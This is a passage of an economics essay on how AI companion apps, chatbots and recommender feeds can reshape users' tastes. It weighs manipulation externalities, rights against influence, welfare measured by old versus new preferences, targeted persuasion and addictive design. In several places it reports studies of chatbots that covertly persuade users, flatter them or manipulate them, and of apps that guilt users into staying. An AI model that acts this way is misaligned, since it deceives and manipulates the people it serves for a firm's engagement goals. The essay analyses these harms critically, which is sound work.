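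The averages may not hold for students in general. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The students thought there was only about a 45% chance that the large-scale Instagram deactivation would happen. Their doubt probably did not exaggerate the result, since those who thought the deactivation more likely put an even lower value on Instagram's existence.

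The experiment establishes an externality but not a change in preferences. A student with fixed tastes can fall into the trap because her friends' use of the app changes her situation. Beliefs may also play a part, since Bursztyn and colleagues allow that some students may misjudge how left out they would be. Either way, firms can raise demand and profit by making it worse to be without the product. The policy brief cites TikTok, which hides comments from people without accounts, and X, which hides full threads.

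People use companion apps alone, so missing out on one is less of a worry, but a similar trap is possible. If a person's friends spend their evenings with AI companions, she has nobody to go out with and may get one herself, even if everyone in the group would prefer the evenings they used to have. No experiment has tested this.

### Changes the user cannot foresee

Sometimes the user would pay less for the product if she knew about the harm. Suppose a company's records show that one subscriber in twenty stops seeing friends within a year, and the company doesn't disclose this. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Market successes and failures* describes a market as missing when people cannot make a beneficial exchange because one side knows more than the other or because nobody can verify the relevant facts. Both obstacles apply here, since the user doesn't know the risk, and if the company promised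 not to change her preferences, neither she nor a court could easily check that it had kept its promise.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, gives such effects a formal definition. The paper concerns the second welfare theorem, according to which a government can, under certain conditions, reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. The theorem takes people's preferences as settled. Perrier instead includes the process that forms them, Φ, which turns a person's history of information and experience into a ranking of options. An action y by someone else, such as a firm, may alter this process, and m(y)(Φ) stands for the altered version. Without its subscripts, the definition of a "manipulation externality" has two formal conditions:

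m(y)(Φ) ≠ Φ

P′ ∩ B ≠ P ∩ B

Here B is the set of options that the person's budget and rights allow, P is the set of options she strictly prefers to the one she has, and P′ is the same set after the firm's action. The first condition is that the action alters how her preferences form. The second is that this changes which of her available options she would prefer to what she has. In addition, nobody can have anticipated the change, priced it, compensated for it or governed it through rights.

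Suppose the user spends $40 a month on dinners with friends and there is nothing she would rather do with the money, so P ∩ B is empty. She starts a free trial of the companion app, which the company has trained to lengthen sessions. A month later she would rather pay $12 for the app and skip a dinner. That option is now in P′ ∩ B, so if she did not anticipate the change and no payment or rule covers it, the company has imposed a manipulation externality on her, even though she is its customer. Perrier, like Arrow, asks whether the effect has a price, not whether the person affected is a party to the deal.

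The definition exempts changes that come from a person's "own admissible learning" or from public information, such as when someone takes a course to learn to enjoy opera or stops liking the app after reading a news report about it. Whether it also exempts the companion user's change depends largely on what counts as "admissible". She learned to like the app by using it, but the company's training shaped every reply, so one could describe the same month as her learning or as the company's action.

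Perrier also exempts any change that leaves P′ ∩ B empty, because the person would still choose what she has. Under this definition, a firm that makes a subscriber fonder of the app she already pays for creates no manipulation externality if she would not change anything else she buys. The definition therefore misses some of the influence that worries critics of companion apps.

Perrier distinguishes this kind of harm from ordinary externalities because "the affected party is the very thing used to evaluate welfare". Soot on Manchester's washing did not change how much people cared about clean clothes, so their preferences could still measure the damage. When an app changes a preference, it changes the standard used to measure the harm. The definition can therefore identify a manipulation externality without establishing how large the harm is, or even whether the person is worse off.

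The theorem that uses this definition is about economies with superintelligent agents, whose capabilities exceed what institutions can verify or respond to. It lists seven conditions needed for the standard proof that a government can be sure of reaching its chosen outcome through prices, transfers and rights. One is that nobody can impose an unpriced manipulation externality after the transfers and before people trade. The theorem doesn't estimate what today's apps do, but the definition doesn't require superintelligence, and an ordinary recommender system could meet it.

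An earlier paper by Perrier on the first welfare theorem, also titled *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), uses a broader category, the "autonomy externality", which includes unpriced effects on attention and beliefs. One example is a firm that sells a cheap service while running technology that shapes its customers' preferences. Perrier grants that manipulation is a familiar market failure that taxes, liability or regulation could correct, but argues that advanced AI makes it more common and larger in scale.

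### Could users sell a right not to be influenced?

Coase's argument suggests another remedy. The law could give users a right not to be influenced, and firms that wanted to influence them would have to buy it. *Manipulation As Theft* (Sunstein, 2022) defends a narrower, moral right against manipulation, on the grounds that manipulation insults people's dignity and autonomy and replaces their choices about their own lives with those of outsiders who know less. But *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (Sunstein, 2025) warns that a legal right against manipulation could be vague and overbroad, and recommends starting with bans on the most egregious practices. A right against all influence would be broader still, since almost any conversation influences the people in it.

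Suppose the law could define the right clearly. Influencing the user would earn the companion's maker an extra $4 a month, and she would want at least $10 a month to put up with it, judging by her present tastes. If she owns the right, the maker won't pay $10 to earn $4, so it leaves her tastes alone. If the maker is free to influence her, she can offer it, say, $6 a month to refrain, and it accepts. As with the rancher's cattle, the law affects who pays, but the outcome is the same under either rule.

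That holds only if the maker and the user bargain before the influence begins. If the maker is free to influence the user and does so before they bargain, she grows fond of the app and no longer wants to pay for the influence to stop. She might even pay to keep it. Who holds the right then determines whether the influence happens, even if bargaining costs nothing. Coase's result fails here because the maker's action changes what the user wants from the bargain, whereas cattle that eat a farmer's crop don't change how he feels about cattle in a way that makes him want the damage to continue.

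Buying the right to change users' preferences in advance would raise a problem of consent. The company could put a waiver in its terms of service, but most users would probably accept it without knowing what they were giving up. The company may not know either, because the chatbot learns during training which replies keep people talking. Asking users later would be no better, because the chatbot may already have influenced their answers. Meaningful consent would have to come first and cover something the company can describe, such as training the chatbot to lengthen sessions.

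Transaction costs are lower than for factory smoke in one respect, because the user and the firm already have a contract and a way to pay each other. Most of the cost would come from enforcement, because a court would have to establish that the user's tastes had changed and that the app caused the change. Researchers have not yet managed this even in controlled experiments. A right over training methods would be easier to enforce. For example, the maker might charge $14 instead of $12 for a version that it does not train on session length, and an auditor could check how the app was trained without examining anyone's tastes. But users who underestimate how easily the app can influence them would see little reason to pay the extra $2.

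A bargain between the user and the firm also does nothing for her friends or children, and it would not free the students from their trap. Bursztyn and colleagues note that the students would like to leave together but cannot commit to it. Each student might sell the right cheaply, because holding out alone would not get anyone else off the app.

Money may also be the wrong remedy. Perrier calls a right non-fungible if no amount of goods could make its holder indifferent to a change in it. Prices and transfers cannot substitute for such a right, so the state has to protect it directly. Freedom from manipulation might be non-fungible for someone who sees manipulation as an insult to her dignity. Others might trade theirs for a free subscription, and a law that banned the trade would stop them.

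### Which label fits which case

Berta points out that a strict definition of externality implicitly limits how much public intervention externalities can justify. Whether a harm is classed as an externality also affects which remedy is likely to work.

| Case | Label | What it implies for policy |
|---|---|---|
| The user neglects her friends for tonight's comfort and later regrets it | Internality | Tools that help her keep her own resolutions, or a tax if the later harm clearly exceeds the present benefit |
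| The firm knows that the app isolates some people and she does not | Missing market, due to unequal information | Disclosure, or liability if a warning would not be enough |
| Her friends and children lose her company | Externality | A tax or regulation, whatever she has agreed to |
| Students stay on an app because others do | Externality, even with fixed tastes | Collective limits on use, and rules against features that make non-use worse |
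| Training leads her to prefer an option she would have rejected, and no price or rule covers this | Manipulation externality, in Perrier's sense | Rules on training methods or a protected right. A tax would first require a choice between her old and new tastes |
| She foresaw the new taste, wanted it and harms nobody | No market failure | None |

The collective limits could be voluntary, such as hours when a whole college stays off social media. Some of the researchers behind the student experiment have founded a company, Nomo, to organise shared breaks, which gives them a commercial interest in the idea. According to the policy brief, it is an open question whether many people will adopt such schemes.

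One companion app could fit several rows, so a regulator adding up the harms has to avoid counting any of them twice. If the user ends up lonely, her loneliness may qualify as both an internality and the result of a manipulation externality, but it is still one loss. Her friends' loss is separate, and her consent to the app does not reduce it.

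## Should harm be measured by old tastes or new ones?

The $12 companion app example involved one user, who would have subscribed even without the persuasion. In a whole market, persuasion can also raise the price and bring in new buyers, which affects both measures.

### A market where persuasion pays

Suppose a single firm sells a subscription that costs nothing to produce. Each person's valuation, the most they would pay for it, is between 0 and 1, and all valuations are equally common. At a price p, a share 1 − p of people subscribe, so the firm earns p(1 − p). Its profit is highest at a price of 0.50, where half of people subscribe and it earns 0.25. Subscribers value the product at 0.75 on average, which is 0.25 more than they pay, so consumer surplus is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

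Now suppose the firm can raise everyone's valuation by an amount s if it spends 1.5s² on persuasion. The best price becomes (1 + s)/2, and profit is

(1 + s)²/4 − 1.5s²

A small increase in s adds revenue at the rate (1 + s)/2 and cost at the rate 3s. These are equal at s = 0.2, so the firm stops there. It charges 0.60, sells to 60% of people and takes in 0.36. After spending 0.06 on persuasion, it keeps 0.30.

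Everyone whose original valuation was at least 0.40 now subscribes. On average, these subscribers valued the product at 0.70 before the persuasion and at 0.90 afterwards. Since they pay 0.60, their average surplus is 0.10 by their old tastes and 0.30 by their new ones. Multiplying each by the 60% who subscribe gives the consumer surplus in the table.

| | Before persuasion | After, by old tastes | After, by new tastes |
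|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Profit after persuasion costs | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total surplus | 0.375 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Measured by old tastes, consumers lose 0.065. People who would have subscribed anyway lose 0.05 of this, because they pay 0.10 more. New subscribers lose the other 0.015, because they pay 0.60 for something they used to value at 0.45 on average. Measured by new tastes, both groups gain. People who would have subscribed anyway still pay 0.10 more, but they now value the subscription 0.20 more.

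Total surplus therefore falls by 0.015 when measured by old tastes and rises by 0.105 when measured by new ones. A regulator might want to tax the persuasion if it used old tastes, but would have no reason to if it used new ones. Dai and Koh (2024), in *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, associate the old-taste measure with manipulation and the new-taste measure with advertising that makes a product more valuable to its buyers.

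### Do wants that producers create count for less?

John Kenneth Galbraith gave the best-known argument for discounting new tastes. In *The Dependence Effect* (1958), he imagined demons who make a man crave silk shirts, kitchenware or chamber pots each morning. If the demons came on their own, it would make sense to supply him with the goods. But if he had cultivated them, and trying to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might be better off with fewer demons.

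Galbraith used the term "dependence effect" for the way production creates the wants it satisfies, passively when people copy their neighbours and actively when firms advertise. He argued that such wants can't be very urgent, since a hungry man doesn't need advertising to make him want food. He concluded only that economists can no longer assume welfare is greater when production is higher, because "it may be the same." In the table, this argument would exclude the extra 0.12 of value that subscribers see in the product after the persuasion, which is the whole difference between the last two columns.

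Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agreed that people would not want most goods if nobody produced them, but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. He argued that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. Nobody wanted novels before there were any, and schools deliberately instil a taste for literature, so Galbraith's argument would imply that literature is worthless.

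Hayek's argument shows that a want can matter even if a producer helped create it, but not that all such wants matter equally. He also argued that no single producer can determine what consumers want, because rival producers and other consumers influence them too. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could do this.

A companion app comes closer to that case than a billboard does. It talks to each user in private, and a user who stops seeing her friends loses the influence that Hayek expected to offset a producer's pressure. But the app may still be far from determining what she wants, since the covert persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested barely moved opinions.

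Hayek's examples also make it hard to justify always measuring harm by old tastes. Suppose an app teaches a listener to love orchestral music. She would once have paid $5 for a concert and would now pay $40. Tickets cost $20, so each concert is a $15 loss by her old tastes and a $20 gain by her new ones. Most people would say the app had done her good.

Always using new tastes has a different problem, because a firm could defend any influence that made users fonder of its product by citing that fondness. The music app should be able to pass a useful standard without the companion app automatically passing too.

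### Does persuasion itself benefit the buyer?

Economists began judging advertising by people's old tastes long before Galbraith. According to *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003), Braithwaite did so in 1928 and found that a monopolist's advertising hurts consumers unless it lowers the price. In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) found that firms advertise too much even by the tastes people have after the advertising, and even if the firms' profits count as a benefit.

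Advertising that raises the price makes existing customers pay more for what they were already buying. The firm counts this as a gain, but it is only a transfer from its customers, so the firm keeps advertising after the benefit to society no longer covers the cost.

Dixit and Norman used the same tastes to value purchases before and after the advertising, whereas the last column of the table uses new tastes only for purchases after it. By new tastes, the original purchases were worth more than the table shows, with a consumer surplus of 0.225 and a total surplus of 0.475. By this measure, persuasion reduces consumer surplus to 0.18 and raises total surplus by only 0.005, to 0.48.

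The last bit of persuasion does more harm than good. If the firm cut s from 0.20 to 0.19, its profit would hardly change, but total surplus would rise by about 0.003 by new tastes and 0.004 by old ones. The user of the $12 companion app would have subscribed without the persuasion, so the $5 spent on persuading her was wasted by either set of tastes, as long as the same set is used throughout. The $15 gain appeared only because the measure changed along with her tastes.

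Fisher and McGowan (1979), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that Dixit and Norman had ignored the possibility that people value the advertising itself (as summarised in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, Alston, Chalfant and Piggott, 1997). For example, an advertised pair of shoes may give the wearer prestige. If so, the right comparison is between 0.375 and 0.48, and the firm persuades too little. Raising s from 0.20 to 0.21 would make each subscriber value the product 0.01 more but raise the price by only 0.005, so total surplus would rise by about 0.003.

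Dixit and Norman answered that the real dispute was whether people have preferences about advertising or advertising merely shifts their preferences among goods. They suspected some economists would choose the first view because they disliked the consequences of the second.

Shapiro (1980), in another comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, raised a separate objection. Dixit and Norman assumed that, judged by the new tastes, the right people were already buying the product before the advertising. If a campaign makes some people love a product they used to ignore, it does good by getting them to buy it, and the analysis leaves out this benefit. The objection does not affect the worked example, where persuasion raises every valuation equally, but it could matter for AI products that influence each user differently.

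Dixit and Norman's result requires advertising to raise the price, and Bagwell reports mixed evidence on whether it does. A free AI feed stays free when users grow fonder of it, so the result may not apply unless the firm raises the price in another way, such as by showing more advertisements. Alston and colleagues also point out that when people have a fixed budget, advertising that increases demand for one good must reduce demand for at least one other. The table covers a single market, so it leaves out any loss of pleasure in the things people give up.

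### One set of tastes throughout

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, developed the idea that people have preferences about advertising into a full theory. They treat an advertisement and the product as complements, like popcorn and films, where having one makes people want the other more. A person's well-being is

U(A, X, Y)

where A is the amount of advertising, X is the amount of the advertised product and Y stands for everything else. More advertising makes an extra unit of the product more valuable, but the advertising itself may be pleasant or unpleasant. The function U never changes, so there are no old and new tastes to choose between. Stigler and Becker had also kept tastes fixed, but in their model advertising affects well-being only through the product.

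Becker and Murphy call an advertisement a good if people would pay for it and a bad if someone would have to pay them to put up with it. A bad advertisement, such as one that arouses envy or guilt, can still increase sales. Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, an article about the theory, compares such advertisements to divorce or unemployment, which make people unhappy and may also make them drink more. Television companies compensate viewers for bad advertisements with programmes.

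Quiggin (2006) argues in *Becker and Murphy on advertising* that this theory mostly supports Galbraith. People sit through television commercials because of the programmes, and nobody would pay to look at a billboard, so most advertising is a bad by Becker and Murphy's test.

The theory also shows why demand is a poor guide to welfare. Suppose training makes the companion app funnier, so that a month of conversations is worth $50 to the user instead of $30, and a month without them is no worse than before. Or suppose training makes the app guilt her about leaving, so that the conversations are still worth $30 but a month without them feels $20 worse. In both cases she would pay up to $50 to keep the app. The jokes make her $20 better off, but the guilt makes her no better off and makes quitting more painful.

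In the worked example, persuasion could also work through guilt or envy, by making everyone who does not subscribe 0.20 worse off. Subscribers would then have a surplus of 0.06, as they do by old tastes, and the 40% who don't subscribe would lose 0.08 in total. Adding the firm's profit of 0.30 gives a total surplus of 0.28. The firm's price, sales and profit would be the same as in the case where total surplus is 0.48, so a regulator could not use sales figures to distinguish the two cases.

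It might help to run an experiment in which researchers describe the app with and without the guilt to new users, offer both versions at the same price and see which they choose. But applying Becker and Murphy's theory would still require assuming that the same unchanging tastes lie behind people's choices before and after the influence. If using the app alters a person's tastes, that assumption is false. Bagwell adds that the theory's predictions often depend on preferences nobody can observe, and that people can't always avoid an advertisement, such as one on a passing bus. A chatbot's influence may be just as hard to avoid, because it can be part of every useful reply.

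Research on recommender systems usually overlooks these difficulties. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) describes the standard account, in which a system estimates what users prefer and then recommends items that are good for them. This account justifies the system by the welfare it produces, so it needs a theory of how choices reveal preferences and which preferences matter for welfare. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent theory of this kind and relies on outdated economics. The gossip app described earlier, for example, could predict its user's clicks very accurately without doing her any good.

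### Relying on choices that people make in sound conditions

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a way to judge welfare when people's choices conflict. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", such as the time of day or the wording of an offer, which can affect a choice but should not affect how an economist evaluates the options. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the conditions. If she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, the method does not rank them.

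If being under a product's influence counts as one of these conditions, the method keeps only the judgements on which old and new tastes agree. Those judgements can still support some policies. In the worked example, cutting s from 0.20 to about 0.11 is an improvement whether old or new tastes are used throughout. Cutting s further is an improvement only by old tastes. The agreement on the first cut disappears if Fisher and McGowan are right that persuasion itself can benefit the buyer.

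In the companion case, the user might object to the app's guilt-inducing goodbyes both before and after she grows fond of it, so the method could count them as harmful. It could not determine whether she is better off spending her evenings with the app, because her old and new choices conflict. The same problem arises with the music app, since the listener would once have refused a $20 concert ticket and would now buy it.

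Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to discard choices that people make in unsound conditions, such as when there is evidence that they misunderstood their options. For the companion user, this might exclude choices she makes while she wrongly believes that her friends find her tiresome, or just after the app has shown her emotional appeals to stay. If she then spent two weeks without the app, learned that her friends don't find her tiresome and chose them over the app, there would be good reason to think her earlier choices of the app were mistakes.

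But she might still choose the app. A supporter of the music app could dismiss the listener's first refusal of a ticket because she didn't yet know what it was like to love music. But the companion's maker could also say that its user once refused the app because she didn't know how comforting it would be. Information alone may not be enough to decide which choice to trust, because each person initially lacked the new taste as well as the information.

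### Looking at what people can do

Another option is to stop measuring welfare by preferences. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which judges people's lives by what they are really able to do and be, such as being healthy, learning, and forming friendships. *From Engagement to Empowerment* (2026) proposes this approach as a common standard for recommender systems, because most of them aim for short-term engagement.

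Ruan applies a similar idea to AI more broadly. In Ruan's theory, a system's value is what it adds to people's lasting capabilities, compared with what would have happened without it. Gains in one area can't make up for a fall below a critical level in another, so even a great deal of entertainment from a companion app could not offset severe isolation.

This standard can distinguish the two apps. The listener has gained an ability to appreciate music and can still do everything she could do before. If the companion user has become so out of practice at friendship that she could not return to it, she has lost an important capability, even if she is content. But if she could easily go back to her friends and prefers the app, the standard gives little reason to object. It could even favour the app for someone who is housebound by illness and uses it to practise conversation.

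Someone has to decide which capabilities belong on the list, and people may reasonably disagree. Hayek accused Galbraith of trying to justify forcing people to spend their income on purposes Galbraith approved of, and a critic could say something similar here. The charge is weaker against a list of capabilities than against a list of approved activities, because people remain free not to use their capabilities. Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Ruan deliberately offers no formula and leaves the calibration to later work, so no one can yet use the theory to calculate the companion user's loss.

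### Asking what people want to want

Measuring harm by meta-preferences gives the user more say. The listener downloaded the music app because she wanted to love music, so her new taste is what she hoped for. The companion user may have wanted company on bad evenings without wanting to lose interest in her friends. Another user might welcome losing that interest, so the same change could harm one person and benefit another.

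Franklin and colleagues consider meta-preferences necessary for any ethics of preference change. They point out that many theories try to serve the preferences people would have with full information, time to reflect and no outside pressure. But choosing these conditions also depends on meta-preferences, since some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. Bernheim and Rangel's method has the same problem, because a user may trust either the choice she made calmly on Sunday morning or what she felt when she was lonely on Saturday night.

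Meta-preferences can also be weak, and Franklin and colleagues say that a weak one should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If a user mildly wishes she were more sociable but loves her evenings with the app, her wish may not be a good enough reason to take the app away.

The app might change her meta-preferences as well. Recording them when she signs up would prevent the firm from taking credit for approval that its app later produced. But people sometimes welcome changes they never asked for. A child whose parents make her practise the piano may be glad of it at twenty, even if she didn't want to love music at eight. A rule based only on what people wanted at the start would count her new taste as a failure.

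### Judging how the taste came about

People may also care about how their tastes change, even when they like the result. Franklin and colleagues cite Colburn's argument that unconscious influence interferes with people's autonomy because they can't correctly understand why they have their preferences. By this standard, learning is acceptable, and so is deliberately shaping one's own character, but manipulation and induced addiction are not.

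The music app passes if it tells the listener what to listen for and she can see how the lessons are changing her taste. The companion app fails if its maker hides that it trains the app to keep her talking. Neither verdict requires deciding whether her old or new tastes are better, or proving that they changed. An auditor would judge more reliably than the users, who may find a manipulative assistant helpful, as most people did in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues.

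The standard can't require people to understand everything that shaped their tastes, because hardly anyone does. Few adults could explain why they love the songs they heard at fifteen. A more practical test is whether a firm hid its methods or exploited a weakness. But a product could pass this test and still have bad results, since a user might know exactly how the companion works and still drift away from her friends. A streaming service that secretly added Bach to its playlists would also fail the test, though many listeners might be delighted.

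A regulator can start judging the process before anyone has been harmed, but this doesn't measure the harm. An auditor who finds that a company secretly trained its app to lengthen sessions still doesn't know whether the average user lost $1 or $1,000, and the regulator can't set a corrective tax without that number.

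## Does competition stop firms from reshaping tastes at users' expense?

Competition protects users from unwanted influence only if they notice the effects and leave because of them. A rival app does little to protect a user who likes how her current app has changed her. Many economic models of such influence include only one firm, and they show what rivals would have to prevent.

### Products that look better than they are

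*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers a user one product at a time and sets the price. A good product is worth 1 to her and a bad one is worth 0, but she can't tell them apart at first. She usually discovers that a product is bad by using it. But some bad products are "glossy", meaning that a feature such as an attractive design or a delayed fee hides the problem for a while.

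Suppose half of all products are good and half of the bad ones are glossy. The user will pay up to 0.50 for a product she hasn't tried, and the platform charges exactly that. If the platform knows no more than she does, she breaks even on average. AI lets the platform learn from similar users which products start out glossy. A product without gloss has a two in three chance of being good, because half of the bad ones have been ruled out. The user doesn't know this and still pays 0.50, so she gains about 0.17 on average. If the product is glossy, it is bad and she loses 0.50.

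Which product the platform offers depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off in days, the user soon stops paying for a glossy product, so the platform earns more by steering her away from it. If it lasts for years, the glossy product is safer to sell, because a third of the others are bad and she would find that out sooner. The platform can even raise the price of a worthless glossy product towards 0.67, because she becomes more confident that it is good as months pass without a problem.

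More choice can make this worse. With the same odds, the chance that at least one product is glossy rises from 44% on a platform with two products to 94% on one with ten. In the working-paper version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), adding a product leaves the user worse off when gloss lasts, she has similar expectations of all the products, and the platform already has enough products.

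The user in this model has false beliefs, but her tastes never change. She wants good products and would drop the glossy one if she knew the truth about it. The harm also depends on her not suspecting the platform. If she treated every surprising offer as a trick, the platform could not exploit what it knows. Acemoglu and colleagues think most people don't understand how much platforms can infer about them. They are unsure whether explaining this would change people's behavior.

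A companion app could be glossy in this sense if it felt supportive for months before the user noticed she had lost touch with her friends. Some of the app's appeal may fade quickly, as the appeal of the warm chatbots did in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, but she may take longer to notice the loss of a friendship.

### Persuading the right people

In Dai and Koh's model, persuasion changes people's tastes, or at least their willingness to pay. Their main example starts from the market in the previous section's worked example, where valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the firm charges 0.50 without persuasion. Raising one person's valuation by d costs the firm 2d². If the firm has to raise everyone's valuation by the same amount, it raises each by 1/7 and charges 4/7, or about 0.57.

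Now suppose the firm knows each person's valuation and can raise it to any level. It spends nothing on people who would pay the full price anyway, and raises other people's valuations exactly to the price whenever this costs less than they will then pay. At a price of 0.82, the firm can raise a valuation by up to 0.64 before the cost, 2 × 0.64² ≈ 0.82, reaches the price. So everyone who originally valued the product at 0.18 or more buys it, and the firm's profit doubles from 0.25 to about 0.50. A monopolist normally limits its price to avoid losing buyers, but targeted persuasion lets this firm charge more and keep them.

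People who would have bought the product at 0.50 now pay 0.32 more. The new buyers pay 0.82 for something they used to value at 0.34 on average. Dai and Koh call consumers "doubly hurt" for these two reasons. The prices in the table are theirs, and the other figures follow from the same assumptions.

| Persuasion | Price | Share who buy | Consumer surplus by old tastes | Consumer surplus by new tastes |
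|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Chosen by the firm, equal for everyone | 0.57 | 57% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Chosen by the firm, targeted | 0.82 | 82% | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Chosen for consumers, targeted | 0.27 | 93% | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Equal persuasion has the same mixed effect on consumers as in the previous section, but targeted persuasion makes them worse off by both their old tastes and their new ones. The firm makes each persuaded buyer like the product just enough to pay its price, so she gains nothing from buying it even by her new tastes. A regulator who thought this model realistic could therefore object to the targeting without deciding whether to judge welfare by old or new tastes.

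The same technology could help consumers. Someone acting for them would raise low valuations to 0.27, so that 93% of people would buy at that price. The firm would then earn 0.25, as much as it gets by selling to half of people at 0.50, and would have no reason to charge more. Most buyers would benefit from the low price, although those who were persuaded would still pay more than they originally valued the product. Dai and Koh note that a platform has some reason to look after consumers if they can shop elsewhere.

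Persuasion becomes more profitable still if the firm also controls what people learn about the product. The firm does best by telling them nothing about how well the product suits them and making them all want it more. In the example, uninformed people would all expect to value the product at 0.50. The firm would raise this to 0.75, sell to everyone at that price and make a profit of about 0.63. A shopping assistant that both describes and recommends products could likewise change people's tastes while leaving them misinformed or uninformed.

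No company can yet adjust people's valuations so precisely, and most of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured wore off within months. The example is more useful for identifying who loses from targeting than for estimating how much they lose.

### Users who see the change coming

A user with enough foresight could protect herself even from a monopolist. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) describes people who know that using a product now will make them want it more later, and who consider the later consequences before they start. Their underlying preferences, which cover both past and present use, stay fixed even as their cravings grow. If a firm makes its product more addictive, such people demand a lower price or refuse to start.

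Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, adapt this idea to free apps that earn money from attention. A farsighted user decides whether to join an app, but once she has joined, a more impulsive side of her decides how long to stay. In one of their examples, her benefit from the app is

1 − e^−(a − d)

where a is the time she spends on it and d is how addictive it is. She has to spend d on the app just to feel as well off as someone who never joined. Each unit of time also costs her 0.5, because she could be doing something else.

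In this example, time is measured in hours per evening and benefits in dollars. If the app is not addictive, she uses it for 42 minutes and gains 15 cents. A monopolist wants more of her time, so it makes the app more addictive until she is only just willing to join, which happens when d is about 18 minutes. She then spends an hour on the app and her gain falls to zero, though her foresight protects her from a net loss.

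If she expects the app to be only half as addictive as it is, the firm can set d as high as 37 minutes before she refuses to join. She then spends 78 minutes an evening on it and is 15 cents worse off than if she had never joined. The firm faces no penalty for the harm she fails to foresee. Such mistakes seem likely with companion apps, because few people have used one long enough to warn others about its effects after ten years.

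### What a rival changes

A second app limits how bad either app can become, because the user can switch. But it also means each app can take time from the other. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, which effect is stronger depends on how much time the user has. The table applies their example to a user who has either 36 or 72 minutes an evening and correctly foresees how addictive the apps are.

| Time available | Addictiveness (d) of a single app | Her gain | Addictiveness (d) of each of two apps | Her gain |
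|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes | 0 minutes | 15 cents | 4 minutes | 11 cents |
| 72 minutes | 18 minutes | 0 cents | 12 minutes | 5 cents |

If a user has only 36 minutes for apps, she would spend them all on a single app even if it were not addictive, so a monopolist has no reason to make it addictive. With two apps, each gets 18 minutes and could take some of the other's share by becoming more addictive. Both do, and each still gets 18 minutes. If the user has 72 minutes, a monopolist can make its app more addictive until she gains nothing from using it. A firm with a rival has to stop earlier, because she could drop its app and keep the other.

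Ichihashi and Kim find that adding apps has much the same effect as reducing the time users have. This is a reason to worry about feeds, games and companions that compete for the same free time. A user can't solve the problem by limiting her own time, because firms design their apps for millions of people and won't redesign them for her.

Competition is better for users when the features that hold their attention also make the app more worthwhile, as when two companion apps compete to be funnier. The harm comes from features that keep people on the app but would put them off joining if they knew about them, such as goodbyes that make users feel guilty for leaving.

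### Would users notice and leave?

In the model, the user sees how addictive each app is before she joins. If she couldn't, a firm would not lose any users by making its app worse, and rivals would still have the same reason to take users' time from each other.

In experiments, covert political persuasion made users like the chatbot tested by Velez and colleagues less, but people generally liked the manipulative assistants tested by Sabour and colleagues and the sycophantic chatbot tested by Ibrahim and colleagues. Competition may therefore discourage political bias and encourage flattery. None of these researchers measured how many people switched to another company's chatbot, which would be better evidence.

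Users can notice advertising more easily than changes in their own tastes. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models an AI answer engine that chooses, for each query, between a response with advertisements and one without. Better alternatives elsewhere make users quicker to leave, which reduces advertising revenue and pushes the engine towards responses without advertisements. This pressure would be weaker for a recommendation that users didn't recognise as advertising.

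Users might also protect themselves by consulting several systems. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that competition among AI models with different aims can serve a user almost as well as a model that shares her aims. The main condition is that her aims are roughly a weighted mix of theirs, with no negative weights. For example, a traveller who cares about both price and comfort could benefit from competition between an assistant that favours cheap hotels and one that favours comfortable ones. But if every companion app values longer sessions for their own sake, every mix of their aims does too, so adding another such app won't help match the aims of a user who doesn't care about session length.

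### Do subscriptions remove the motive?

Ichihashi and Kim also consider apps that charge a flat price and earn nothing from attention. Making such an app addictive would only reduce what a farsighted user would pay to join, so the firms don't do it. Yet she may prefer the free apps. Suppose, in the same example, that she has an hour to divide between two apps and no other use for it. The paid apps cost 15 cents each and leave her with a gain of 48 cents, while the free, mildly addictive ones leave her with a gain of 56 cents.

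The user in this model pays once, before she joins. A companion app that bills monthly has had a month to influence her by the second bill, so although a subscription removes one motive for influence, the app's maker still has a reason to make cancelling painful. In Dai and Koh's model, the firm also charges a flat price, and reshaping tastes doubles its profit.

Many companies now combine subscriptions with advertising. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Users could avoid them by paying for a more expensive plan or accepting fewer free messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. By the end of August, the advertisements were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is less than $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than a billion weekly users, though some don't see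 advertisements. The business is growing quickly. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported over 100,000 advertisers so far and a total of 89 countries.

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system chooses ads partly by the context and intent of the current conversation, and advertisers can pay per view or per click. Payment per click, like a sales commission, can make even a short conversation profitable.

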